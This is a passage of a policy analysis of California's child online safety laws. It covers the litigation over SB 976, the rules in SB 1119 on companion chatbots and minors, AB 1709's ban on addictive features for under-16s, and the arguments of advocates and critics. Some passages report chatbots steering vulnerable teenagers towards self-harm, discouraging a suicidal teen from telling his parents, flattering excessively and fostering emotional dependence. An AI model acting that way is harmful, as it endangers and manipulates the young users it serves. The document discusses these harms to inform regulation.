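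NetChoice appealed, and in January 2025 the appeals court put the whole law on hold. The remaining provisions had been due to take effect on 1 February, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit blocks California law protecting kids from social media addiction* (2025). The hold lasted into September, so for most of 2025 nobody could measure the law's effect on children's feeds.

On 9 September 2025, the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the district court's decision except on the default that hides "likes", and told the district court to change its injunction accordingly. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025) welcomed the ruling because it allowed most of SB 976 to take effect while the case continued. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on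 California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) likewise treated the feed rule as the key part of the law. EPIC had filed briefs supporting the state in both courts.

The Ninth Circuit ruled that NetChoice could not argue on its members' behalf about how their individual feeds worked, because every platform designs its algorithm differently. Meta, TikTok and Google then each sued separately on 13 November 2025, according to the Daily Journal (2025). They challenged the consent rule, the one-hour default and the parental setting for a feed that does not use personal data.

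Judge Edward Davila, who had handled the original case, rejected their requests on 5 August 2026. He found that the companies had not shown that these provisions probably violated their right to free speech (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The order also lists the three provisions that the court had blocked in 2024, including the one on annual figures.

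The companies appealed and asked Davila to suspend the feed rules during the appeal. Davila refused again later that month because they had not shown that compliance would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). They took the same request to the Ninth Circuit on 10 September, the day Newsom signed the new package, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). In October the state urged the court to uphold the restrictions, according to Davis's *California To Court*.

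By November 2026, SB 976 had been law for more than two years but had never operated as written. Its consent rule had survived each challenge that reached a ruling, while its notification limits, overnight setting, "likes" setting and reporting duty had not. Even where a ruling let the state enforce a rule, platforms may not have begun to follow it, so any study of the law's first years would have to find out when each platform changed its feeds for Californian minors.

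Meta's August 2026 settlement makes the effect of SB 976 even harder to measure, because the settlement's limits on "likes" and school-hours notifications resemble the suspended parts of the law. If teenagers now use Instagram less at school, researchers will have to separate the settlement's effect from the law's.

### Warning labels and age signals

AB 56 and AB 1043 were still in the future, since both had a start date of 1 January 2027.

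According to the California Legislature's *Social media* (2025), AB 56 adds a chapter on warning labels to the Health and Safety Code, next to SB 976. The label tells young users about the mental health risks associated with social media. A platform must show it when a user first opens the service each day, again after three hours of use, and then at least once an hour. Platforms don't have to show it to users they have reasonably determined to be adults. As with SB 243's reminders, the law can ensure that teenagers see a message but can't ensure that they stop scrolling.

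Neither AB 56 nor AB 1043 requires companies to send the state annual figures. AB 1043 as signed gives operating system providers until 1 July 2027 to offer a way to enter the user's age on devices set up before 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025) describes AB 56, AB 1043 and SB 243 together as turning technology companies into gatekeepers of young people's online safety.

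Under AB 1043, a developer that receives an age signal counts as knowing the user's age range. Once the signals begin, operators may therefore have to extend SB 243's reminders and limits on sexual content to many teenagers they previously treated as adults. The chatbot reports due in July 2027 will cover 2026, before the signals began, so they could make SB 243 look weaker than it later becomes.

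### How far the premise holds

The complaint about timing fits SB 243 best. The law was in force, its reporting date was fixed, and Newsom signed SB 1119 almost ten months before that date. Waiting for the first reports would have delayed SB 1119 by more than those ten months. SB 243 took about eight and a half months from introduction to signature, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's timeline. At that pace, a bill introduced in January 2028, after a study of the first reports, would become law in the autumn of 2028, two years after SB 1119. Legislators could have acted a year sooner by amending a bill already before them in the summer of 2027, but they would have had only weeks to study the figures.

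The wait probably would not have given them what Shekhovtsova asks for either. The reports will record what companies did but will include no outcome data, so they could not prove that SB 243 had made children safer. Proving that would take information that the law does not require operators to collect. The reports could still show that an operator had an implausibly low number of referrals or an inadequate protocol, which would be useful to know before writing stricter rules.

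No one knows when the missing SB 976 figures will arrive, because that depends on whether the state can revive the reporting duty in court or legislators write a new one. If California had to wait for data before passing stricter laws, companies would have an incentive to challenge every reporting requirement, since a successful challenge would also delay further regulation. The companies may have had sound legal reasons to object to this one, but the lack of SB 976 data is still weaker evidence that legislators acted hastily than the lack of SB 243 data.

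AB 56 and AB 1043 support the premise in a different way. Neither law had begun to apply, so there were no results to ignore. Shekhovtsova can fairly object that California approved new limits on social media features before it had tried the warning labels it approved a year earlier in AB 56. The objection is weaker for AB 1043, which gives companies information about users' ages. The 2026 rules for minors also depend on that information, so AB 1043 is better seen as groundwork for them than as a lighter alternative that the state abandoned too soon.

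The table gives the position for each law when the commentary appeared.

| Law | Start date | Data required | Data available in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, companion chatbots | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Number of crisis referrals and descriptions of protocols, sent to the state each year; protocol details on operators' websites | Protocol details where operators had published them; annual reports not yet due |
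| SB 976, personalised feeds | Appeals court lifted its hold on most of the law in September 2025; duty to determine age from 1 January 2027 | Yearly public counts of minor users, parental consents and use of parental controls | No required counts, because a court had suspended the duty to publish them |
| AB 56, warning labels | 1 January 2027 | No annual report | None, because the law had not started |
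| AB 1043, age signals | 1 January 2027; 1 July 2027 for devices already set up | No annual report | None, because the law had not started |

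## What do the 2026 laws require?

The September 2026 package rewrites part of SB 243, which had been in force for eight months, and removes a choice that SB 976 gave parents of children under 16. Legislators rewrote the two main bills before sending them to the governor, so many summaries describe rules that never became law. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists five rounds of amendments to the chatbot bill, the last on 28 August, three days before the final votes.

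### Chatbot users of unknown age

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and protects everyone under 18. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) gives operators two ways to handle users whose age they do not know.

The operator can find out the user's age by asking for the age bracket that AB 1043 makes operating systems and app stores pass on. If that fails, it must determine the user's age under SB 976, which leaves the methods to the attorney general's regulations. Alternatively, the operator can give every user the protections meant for children. It then may not loosen the default settings, which include a limit of two hours a day, until it actually knows that a user is an adult. Adults would therefore have to convince the operator of their age before chatting for more than two hours in a day.

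SB 1119 removes the advantage companies gained under SB 243 by not asking users' ages. Its protections for minors still don't cover a 14-year-old whose phone reports that the user is an adult.

An operator can also bar minors altogether, which exempts it from nearly all the duties described below. It then only has to determine users' ages and publish a general description of how it does so. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he feared that companies would bar minors, but SB 1119's duties are easier to meet, so fewer companies may do so.

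The law exempts chatbots that universities and colleges provide exclusively for education, and those that employers provide exclusively for work. It has no matching exemption for high schools.

### Before release and in a crisis

Before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits minors must assess the risk of four kinds of harm to them:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
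- severe psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- illegal discrimination

The written assessment summarises the results of the company's tests, cites the public benchmarks and research behind them, and describes any child safety experts the company consulted. If the company relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no tests of its own. The company must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it has identified.

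The enacted law ties these assessments to releases, although *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026) described them as annual. A chatbot already on the market on 1 July 2027, when the duty begins, needs no assessment until its maker materially changes it. Companies update their models often, so few chatbots are likely to go unassessed for long.

SB 1119 also expands the crisis protocol. As under SB 243, an operator must refer a child who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things. It can alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child it is doing so, unless the alert would risk serious harm to the child. Or it can offer the child a direct connection to 988, the national crisis line, or an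 equivalent service.

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the law lets the operator choose the helpline instead of alerting parents, although CalMatters reported on the day of the signing that operators would have to alert parents. The operator must tell a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" conversations with the chatbot. "Based on" could describe either the cause of the harm or how the operator learned of it.

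In such a case, or after alerting a parent, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Those records could matter in court, as the chat history does in the Raine case.

### Time limits, memory and conversation

For every child user, an operator must start with these settings:

- Continuous sessions end after one hour.
- Total use of the operator's chatbots stops after two hours a day.
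- Push notifications are off.
- The chatbot does not draw on earlier conversations in new ones.

Only a parent can change them, and only by linking an account to the child's. Without a linked account, they stay in place until the user turns 18. Parents can also block access completely for a child under 16, but the law does not require operators to offer that control for 16- and 17-year-olds. Operators must promote the parental controls through reminders and tutorials.

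The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may turn memory on by default for them if it has effective controls to stop remembered conversations from weakening its safety measures, for example by bringing a user back to a risky topic. It may also let them reopen old conversations if it does not use these to build a lasting profile.

The time limits have gaps. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a teenager who runs out of time on one company's chatbot could move to another's. The law also does not specify how long a break must last before a new one-hour session can begin.

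The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to harm themselves or others, use drugs or alcohol, or eat in a disordered way. The chatbot must not discourage a child from confiding in a suitable adult, or suggest hiding its use from parents. Unless it is a regulated medical device, it must not try to diagnose or treat a child.

Other rules concern attachment. The operator must try to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or to have emotions, using excessive flattery, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. It must also keep the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Companies may offer companion chatbots to children if they follow these rules, but the last rule fits oddly with the law's definition, which covers chatbots because they can meet a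 user's social needs.

SB 1119 also bars companies from selling a child's personal information or using what a child reveals in a chat to target advertising. However, they may show age-appropriate advertisements based on interests the child expresses in the current session if they label the advertisements and do not use the information to build a profile. Operators that admit minors must publish a child safety policy that describes their main protections in general terms.

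### Audits, lawsuits and penalties

An operator must have an independent auditor check its compliance by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later. It must have further audits every two years and before any major change that its own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audits. The other duties have no exemption for small companies.

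The operator must send the attorney general a summary of each audit within 30 business days and post a more general summary on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential, and the operator may first redact trade secrets.

The statute contains two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, another bill from the same session, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Only the first version contains detailed rules on auditors' independence. According to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *California Governor Signs Laws Protecting Kids From Risks of Social Media* (2026), Newsom signed two separate laws on independent AI evaluation the day before he signed the child safety package, and one of them creates a registry of AI auditors.

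Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children, or parents on their behalf, can also sue, but only if a violation harmed the child. Their claims must concern the crisis protocol, the safeguards, the default settings, the AI notices or the conversation rules. They cannot sue over a skipped risk assessment or audit. Emotional harm counts only if the distress was serious, and financial loss counts only if it exceeds $1,000.

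These conditions make the new private right of action narrower than the one in SB 243, which sets minimum damages of $1,000 per violation. The older right still applies to the parts of SB 243 that remain.

### What SB 1119 replaces in SB 243

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors: the AI notice, the break reminder every three hours and the limits on sexual content. It keeps the annual reports to the state and the duties that protect users of any age.

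Most of the replacements are stricter. For instance, SB 1119 extends the limits on sexual content to simulated romance and obscene exchanges. But operators gain some freedom over reminders. SB 1119 requires them to repeat the AI notice "periodically" during long conversations and to provide usage reminders, but sets no interval for either.

The deletion has no delayed start, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacements. Going by SB 1119 alone, operators would apparently have no specific duty under either law during those months to remind a known minor to take a break. SB 300, Padilla's other chatbot bill, would amend the same section and might change this. LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) shows it awaiting a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July 2026. Operators may also leave their existing reminders on.

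The deletion strengthens Shekhovtsova's complaint. Unless another bill preserves SB 243's duties towards minors, they will have lasted only one year, and the first annual reports will arrive on the day stricter duties replace them. The following year's reports will cover 2027, when the rules change partway through, so nobody will be able to compare two full years under the lighter law.

### AB 1709 and the under-16s

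The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) prohibits a covered platform from providing an "addictive feature" to anyone under 16. It names two such features, personalised feeds and autoplay, but does not define autoplay. The attorney general can add more features by regulation.

Infinite scroll is not on the list, although CalMatters gave it as an example when Newsom signed the bill. In April 2026 the bill's definition mentioned notifications and infinite scroll, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law mentions them only in its introductory findings. Unless the attorney general adds infinite scroll, a platform may let a 15-year-old scroll endlessly through posts from accounts she follows.

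The law covers any website or app that offers an addictive feature as "a significant part" of its service, but does not define "significant". It excludes sites where users interact only to buy, sell or review things, and services whose feeds exist mainly for cloud storage. The law could apply beyond social media, since a film streaming service may also use autoplay. However, a prosecutor would have to show that the feature was meant to maximise engagement and foreseeably leads to compulsive use. The attorney general can adjust the law's scope by regulation.

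A 15-year-old can still have an account and post. As under SB 976, she can also exchange private messages, search, and see posts from people she follows. She can open the next video in a creator's series if it does not start automatically. But the platform decides whether to offer this version. If it does not, it must delete her account and the personal information tied to it.

Platforms must verify a user's age before providing either feature, so they must check adults too. They use the same device signal and fallback as chatbot operators. Only the attorney general and local public prosecutors can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $25,000 per affected minor for negligent violations and $50,000 for knowing ones, several times higher than SB 1119's maximums.

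People still describe the bill as an account ban because of its history, which CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026) records in successive official summaries. The bill began as a statement that the legislature intended to set a minimum age for social media accounts. Legislators then turned it into a ban on accounts for under-16s and later added regulatory powers for the attorney general and an e-Safety Advisory Commission.

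Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026) confirms that the ban was still in the bill when the Assembly passed it in May. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered a version that also included the ban, and its *AB 1709* describes that version as following Australia's lead.

By the end of July, legislators had replaced the ban on accounts with the ban on features. EPIC had worked with them on the amendments, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation saw no major change (*Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It*, 2026).

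On 31 August the Senate passed the final version 39 to 0, and the Assembly approved the Senate's changes 78 to 0. Parts of the old bill remain. The findings still include a defense of a "minimum age requirement for social media use", and GovBuddy's summary still describes an account ban, although the text below it expressly allows accounts.

### One teenager's feed under two laws

Suppose a 15-year-old follows 60 accounts and watches a lot of skateboarding videos. The platform wants to use her viewing history to show her more from people she does not follow. The table compares what SB 976 and AB 1709 each allow.

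| Her situation | SB 976 | AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| The platform knows her age and no parent has consented | Posts from accounts she follows, but no feed based on her viewing history | The same |
| A parent consents | The skateboarding feed, limited by default to one hour a day | Still no skateboarding feed |
| The platform does not know her age | The feed until the end of 2026; from 2027 the platform must determine that she is an adult or obtain consent | No feed until the platform has verified her age |
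| She turns 16 | A parent's consent remains necessary until she is 18 | The ban no longer applies to her |

AB 1709 hardly changes a minor's feed if the parents would have refused consent anyway. It makes the most difference to families that would have agreed. Legislators could not know how many such families there were without the blocked SB 976 figures on parental consent.

Under the two laws together, the teenager moves from a ban to a rule based on her parents' consent when she turns 16, and neither law restricts her once she turns 18.

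### Chatbot toys and the other bills

SB 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain companion chatbots until 1 January 2031. The enacted definition, given in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), covers physical products designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The bill first covered toys for children aged 12 or younger, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867)* (2026). By March it covered toys for anyone under 18, and Reason Foundation criticised that version. The final age limit partly addresses the foundation's concern about tutoring tools, but not its objection that the ban ignores safeguards. Talking toys that only follow simple commands can stay on sale if they do not count as companion chatbots. In Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, the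 bill's author justifies the pause by citing researchers' findings that AI toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. Injured people can sue under the same provision as for SB 243.

Newsom's other 2026 measures on children and technology include the following, some of which may overlap:

- **Liability:** large social media companies face penalties of up to $1 million per child if they negligently harm children through their platforms.
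- **Age checks:** a revision of the state's age assurance requirements.
- **Abuse material:** wider responsibilities for companies to act on child abuse content.
- **Children's data:** a bar on making children hand over their data as a condition of using a service.
- **School laptops:** a right for families to decline school-issued laptops.
- **Digital literacy:** student-backed bills that the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed.
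- **Student protections and removal of childhood videos:** the measures that Shekhovtsova praised.

The main laws start at different times. AB 1709 and SB 867 set no start date, so they begin on 1 January 2027 unless the technology companies now suing block them first. KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates* (2026) also reports this date.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | AB 1709's feature ban and SB 867's toy ban begin; SB 1119's age rule begins and its deletions from SB 243 take effect |
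| 1 July 2027 | SB 1119's risk assessments, crisis duties, default settings and advertising limits begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's chatbot complaint system and for operators' first tests of their safety controls with families |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for large operators' first audits |
| 1 January 2031 | The toy ban expires |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

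### How prescriptive are the new laws?

Shekhovtsova calls California's new approach more prescriptive. Separating the laws' requirements into design mandates, notices, and procedures helps test that description. A company must follow the procedures but largely decides their results.

| Kind of duty | SB 243 | SB 1119 | AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | AI notices, break reminders, warning about suitability | AI notices, usage reminders, labels on advertisements, public safety policy | None |
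| Procedures | Crisis protocol, annual reports | Risk assessments, mitigation, stronger crisis protocol, audits, record-keeping | Age verification, deletion of some accounts |
| Design mandates | Limits on sexual content for known minors | Default settings, parental controls, conversation rules, limits on advertising | No personalised feeds or autoplay for under-16s |

AB 1709 prohibits two features by name, with no exception for parental consent or for a safer version of the feature. Stanciuc contrasts it with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to offer a feed that does not profile the user, and with an Australian proposal to prompt users to switch ranking off. Both leave the choice to the user. SB 867 goes further than AB 1709 because it removes a whole class of product from sale.

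SB 1119 is more mixed. It lets companies decide how to test for harm and how to reduce it, and even its time limits are defaults that a parent can lift. But those limits are effectively fixed for a teenager whose parents never link an account. If many parents ignore the controls, the law will work much more like a ban on long conversations than its wording suggests.

The conversation rules are hard to classify. They restrict what the product may do without specifying how engineers must achieve this, and they require "reasonable measures" rather than perfect results. Some are also vague. Reason Foundation had objected to Washington state's rule on "excessive praise", and California's version adds only that the praise must be disproportionate to the context. Vague wording gives companies more freedom than a precise mandate would, but less certainty about whether they have complied.

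So the label is accurate for the package as a whole but too simple for its chatbot law, SB 1119. Much of that law imposes flexible duties of the kind that critics of design mandates often prefer. It is also less prescriptive than the law it amends about how often reminders must appear.

### What the new duties will record

Several new duties will create information that did not exist under the earlier laws. Auditors must describe the tests companies ran to check whether their safeguards work, which is closer to what Shekhovtsova wants than SB 243's count of crisis referrals. Operators must also test their safety controls with representative groups of children and parents every two years. These tests could show whether families can find and use the controls, though the law does not require companies to publish the results.

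The public will see little of this material. Risk assessments stay with the company unless an auditor or a court asks for them, and the published audit summaries need only be general. An earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to set up a process for qualified researchers, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 1119*. The enacted law omits both that process and the annual public report on the audits that GovBuddy's summary mentions.

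The $500 million threshold is also likely to exempt most makers of companion chatbot apps from the audits until 2032. The same legislative analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 such apps in use worldwide.

Complaints may provide earlier warnings. Starting in July 2027, operators must let outsiders report incidents to them, and the attorney general must open a public complaint system by the start of 2028. A rise in complaints could result from a dangerous product or from publicity about the new system.

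AB 1709 requires much less of platforms. They do not have to report how many under-16s they identified, how many accounts they deleted or how many children moved to a feed without recommendations. The seven-member e-Safety Advisory Commission must report to the legislature and the governor each year on its activities and recommendations. It may study how age restrictions affect different groups of young people and how well age checks work, but the law gives it no power to demand data from platforms.

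## How do child safety advocates answer?

No child safety group appears to have published a reply to Shekhovtsova in the month after the commentary came out. Advocates and legislators had already argued for the 2026 laws in letters, hearings and press statements from mid-2025 to September 2026, but they were responding to the technology industry and each other, not to Reason Foundation. Several of their arguments still bear on whether California should have waited.

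### Divisions over the chatbot bills

The most prominent advocate is Common Sense Media, a San Francisco nonprofit that rates films, apps and games for parents. It sponsored AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, and AB 1709, the 2026 law on social media features. In California a bill's sponsor is usually the outside group that promotes it to legislators. Wiener also names Common Sense Media as the sponsor of SB 1119, Adam's Law, but according to the California Legislature's July 2026 analysis, the bill's authors sponsored it themselves.

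Common Sense Media at first supported SB 243 too. In 2025 it welcomed the greater transparency the bill would bring to chatbot users of all ages, but it dropped its support after amendments that, according to CalMatters (2025), advocates thought conceded too much to the industry. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the critics objected to "industry-friendly exemptions". Tech Oversight California, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, also backed AB 1064 instead.

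The 2026 bill, SB 1119, divided advocates again. The Children's Advocacy Institute, part of the University of San Diego School of Law, wrote to legislators on 9 April that it opposed the bill unless they amended it. The California Legislature's analysis for a Senate hearing that month therefore lists the institute among the opponents, next to the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which could make them look like allies. By July the institute had moved to "support if amended", along with Parent Collective and Oakland Privacy, and all three wanted a stronger bill. Children Now and Encode, an AI policy group, supported the bill but also wanted it strengthened. Mothers Against Media Addiction, which had also abandoned SB 243, supported the 2026 bill in both April and July.

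The final text was weaker than the July version in several ways. The July version would have required operators to alert a linked parent within 12 hours when a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, but the enacted law makes such alerts optional in most cases. It also requires audits every two years instead of every year. In *A Victory for Children*, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's three authors, said that they had negotiated for months and had not yielded on essential safeguards. The Children's Advocacy Institute may have been less satisfied. Its *Bills for this Session* records Newsom's signature on SB 1119 but still lists the institute's position as "support if amended".

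### Divisions over social media and age checks

Advocates disagreed more sharply about Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's AB 1709 because some thought the early version would backfire. In June 2026, EPIC warned that the unamended bill, which banned accounts for under-16s, would not achieve its purpose and would be struck down in court, setting a precedent that could set back broader efforts to protect children online.

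Common Sense Media supported both versions of the bill. In May its founder and chief executive, James Steyer, praised the one that banned accounts, and on 10 September the group celebrated the one that allows them. The Children's Advocacy Institute first asked legislators to let parents sue under the bill. It wrote in support in June, although the enacted law leaves enforcement to public prosecutors.

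Lowenthal accepted the change from an account ban to a feature ban. EPIC thanked him and his staff for drawing on young people's experiences as well as its legal advice.

Another group, the conservative Christian Family Policy Alliance, thinks the age checks underlying these laws are too weak. In *California Just Made It Easier for Kids to Lie*, it attacks AB 1043, Wicks's age signal law, as a gift to the technology companies that supported it. Children who enter a false age could also escape SB 1119 and AB 1709, which rely on the same signals.

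### The ballot measure with OpenAI

A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media tried to take the issue directly to voters. It filed a measure for the November 2026 ballot, the California Kids AI Safety Act, which reused much of the vetoed bill. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, the measure also went further:

- The attorney general would sort children's AI products into four levels of risk, and companies could not offer the most dangerous ones to children.
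- Developers would have to commission independent safety audits and register their products with the attorney general.
- A child who suffered actual harm could claim $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million, or three times the actual damages if that was more.

The campaign began with $1 million and needed 546,651 signatures to reach the ballot. In early 2026, Common Sense Media switched to the joint measure with OpenAI. Other advocates objected, partly because they preferred the ordinary legislative process, and the two organisations then dropped the measure.

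Mistakes are easier to correct in a bill than in a ballot measure, because critics can ask for amendments before a bill passes, while voters can only accept or reject a measure as written. MultiState also notes that wording drafted in 2025 would not have become law until 2027, a long time for such a fast-changing technology. It adds that legislators could have amended the measure afterwards, though California's constitution allows this only if the measure itself permits it or voters approve the change.

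SB 1119 and its parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, built on the joint measure, so while Adam Raine's parents were suing OpenAI, the company helped draft the starting point for a law that bears their son's name. A critic of regulation could see this as a large company helping write rules that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. American Innovators Network, an industry group, told the legislature that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. But the hearings gave other advocates and companies a chance to change the framework, which a ballot measure would not have done.

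### Harm that is already happening

Advocates' main argument for acting quickly is that children have already died. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support*, a 2025 appeal for AB 1064, cites at least three teenagers who took their own lives after confiding in AI, including Sewell Setzer III, Adam Raine and 13-year-old Juliana Peralta of Colorado. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), Steyer said the group had documented chatbots steering vulnerable users towards self-harm, and called such findings an emergency.

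The legislators who wrote the bills made the same case. In a statement published by the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that what happened to Adam Raine "is not an edge case; it is a warning." Wicks spoke of the many parents who had described harm to their children. The Raine family made the argument in Sacramento in April, ArcaMax reports. After the final vote, Matthew and Maria Raine said that companies had released powerful chatbots to children with vastly inadequate protections.

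A critic can take these deaths seriously and still point out that a count of them can't show how much danger the chatbots add. Common Sense Media itself reports that nearly three-quarters of teenagers have used AI companions. If use is that common, some teenagers who die by suicide will have confided in a chatbot even if it made no difference.

But legislators don't always need to know how common a harm is. If a chat record shows a chatbot discouraging a suicidal teenager from telling his parents, they can reasonably prohibit that behaviour. The rule does little harm, since it is hard to think of anyone who would want the behaviour allowed. Two-hour limits and memory settings are harder to justify this way because they also restrict harmless conversations.

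Some critics of the laws accept the need for chatbot regulation. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) says that recent suicides, shootings and cases of radicalisation show a clear need for effective rules. It objects to copying age verification and outright bans from social media policy because, it argues, they cut children off from benefits instead of targeting risks.

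According to the Senate's April analysis, companion chatbots can help people practise social skills, learn and feel less lonely. A mistaken rule could take these benefits away from teenagers who have few alternatives. A lonely 15-year-old who reaches SB 1119's daily limit might talk to a friend or go to sleep, but might also move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. The existence of an emergency does not show which is more likely.

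The laws' timetable also fits poorly with talk of an emergency. Most of SB 1119's duties begin on 1 July 2027, nearly ten months after Newsom signed it. California allows urgency bills, which take effect at once if two-thirds of each house agree. SB 1119 passed by 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, well above that threshold, yet the April analysis lists it as a non-urgency bill. A law passed in 2028 would have started later still, and companies need time to build parental controls and link accounts, but it is less clear why they needed ten months to improve their crisis referrals.

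### What the companies already know

If Steyer is right, much of the information that Shekhovtsova complains is missing already exists, but the public can't see it. He said in May 2026 that technology companies had spent years studying how children behave, when they are most vulnerable and how to keep them coming back (Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709 to Protect Children* (2026)).

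Advocates often cite Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee who disclosed internal company documents in September 2021. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* points out that her disclosure came 17 years after Facebook's launch. On this view, a state that waits for companies to produce evidence may not get it until someone leaks it. NetChoice's success in blocking SB 976's reporting duty supports this argument.

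This is probably the advocates' best answer to the argument about timing, because a company should not be able to benefit from the absence of information it withheld.

The argument has limits. A social media company may know what keeps a teenager watching without knowing whether a parental consent rule improves that teenager's sleep. Haugen's documents came from Facebook, so they reveal little about chatbot makers, many of which are small and new. No company could have known the effect of SB 243 until the law had been in force for a while, and even then it would have had to compare teenagers' lives before and after.

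If secrecy is the problem, the most direct remedy is to make companies disclose more. California did less of this than advocates might have hoped. Legislators dropped researchers' access to audit data from SB 1119 and did not ask platforms for any figures in AB 1709. A critic can therefore point out that the advocates' complaint about hidden data is a reason to pass a different law from the ones they celebrated.

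### Was SB 243 a trial or a compromise?

Asking whether the lighter rules work makes most sense if California intended them as a test, but neither SB 243's supporters nor its detractors described the law that way. Padilla, who wrote it, called its safeguards nation-leading in 2026 but said it was vital to build on them. Steyer had said when Newsom signed the law that it "provides minimal protections for children and families", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

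The same report cites Tech Oversight California's estimate that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against the state's AI bills in the first six months of the 2025 session. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign for the veto of AB 1064. If lobbying determined how weak SB 243 was, its terms were not chosen for being the least intrusive way to protect children. Advocates saw no reason to spend years testing terms they had opposed.

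A critic can reply that a law's origins don't affect whether it works. SB 243 might have reduced harm even though its authors had to bargain over it. Steyer judged the law before it took effect, so he was predicting its effects.

Nearly every law is also a compromise, so if that were reason enough not to wait for results, legislatures would never have to wait. SB 1119 is a compromise too, as the changes after July show, and the groups that wanted more could use the same argument to demand another law in 2027.

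The advocates are right that California did not abandon a planned trial, since it never planned one. But Shekhovtsova can still argue that SB 243 gave the state a chance to learn something, whatever legislators intended. Advocates would do better to point out how little the state would have learned from the reports due in 2027.

### Products and speech

Advocates also say that the laws regulate product design rather than speech. Steyer said that AB 1709 "goes after the design, not the speech". Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children* (2026) uses similar language about the chatbot bills. On this view, a personalised feed is like a faulty safety catch, and the state can require the company to fix it without deciding which posts a teenager may read.

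The distinction makes it easier to justify acting early, because people generally accept product safety rules on weaker evidence than they would want for government restrictions on what anyone can say or read.

This description did not fit AB 1709 well when Steyer gave it, because the bill's proposed ban on accounts would have stopped under-16s from posting. It fits the enacted law better. On 1 September, Megan Iorio of EPIC called the law's approach effective, but this too was a prediction, because the feature ban was not due to begin for another four months.

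The line between design and speech is harder to draw for chatbots. Timers and notification settings are clearly design features, but a chatbot's product is text, and SB 1119's rules against excessive flattery or claims to have emotions restrict what that text contains. Advocates can argue that these rules silence no one because no person is speaking. Critics can answer that teenagers have an interest in what they read even if a machine wrote it.

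Industry groups raised a separate problem in April in the *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026). The bill defined "child" but not "user", so some of its duties seemed to cover adults too. The final law can still restrict adults if an operator does not establish their age.

Steyer has also compared social media to tobacco, saying that AB 1709 would stop platforms from handing a child the digital equivalent of a pack of cigarettes. The comparison works as a warning about companies that profit from compulsive use. It is less useful for judging what teenagers could lose through regulation, because social media also gives them news and introduces them to people who share an unusual hobby. It also implies that the harm is as well established as the harm from smoking, which critics of AB 1709 dispute.

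### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Advocates think companies should have to show their products are safe before offering them to children, while Shekhovtsova would put the burden of proof on the state. AB 1064 would have written the advocates' position into law for chatbots.

While evidence is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses, since a chatbot maker can't prove that its product will never encourage self-harm and California can't prove that SB 243 has failed. The two sides can therefore agree on all the data and still reach opposite conclusions. The Senate's April analysis, for example, says that the full effects of chatbots on children are unknown and that many existing studies call for both further research and meaningful safeguards.

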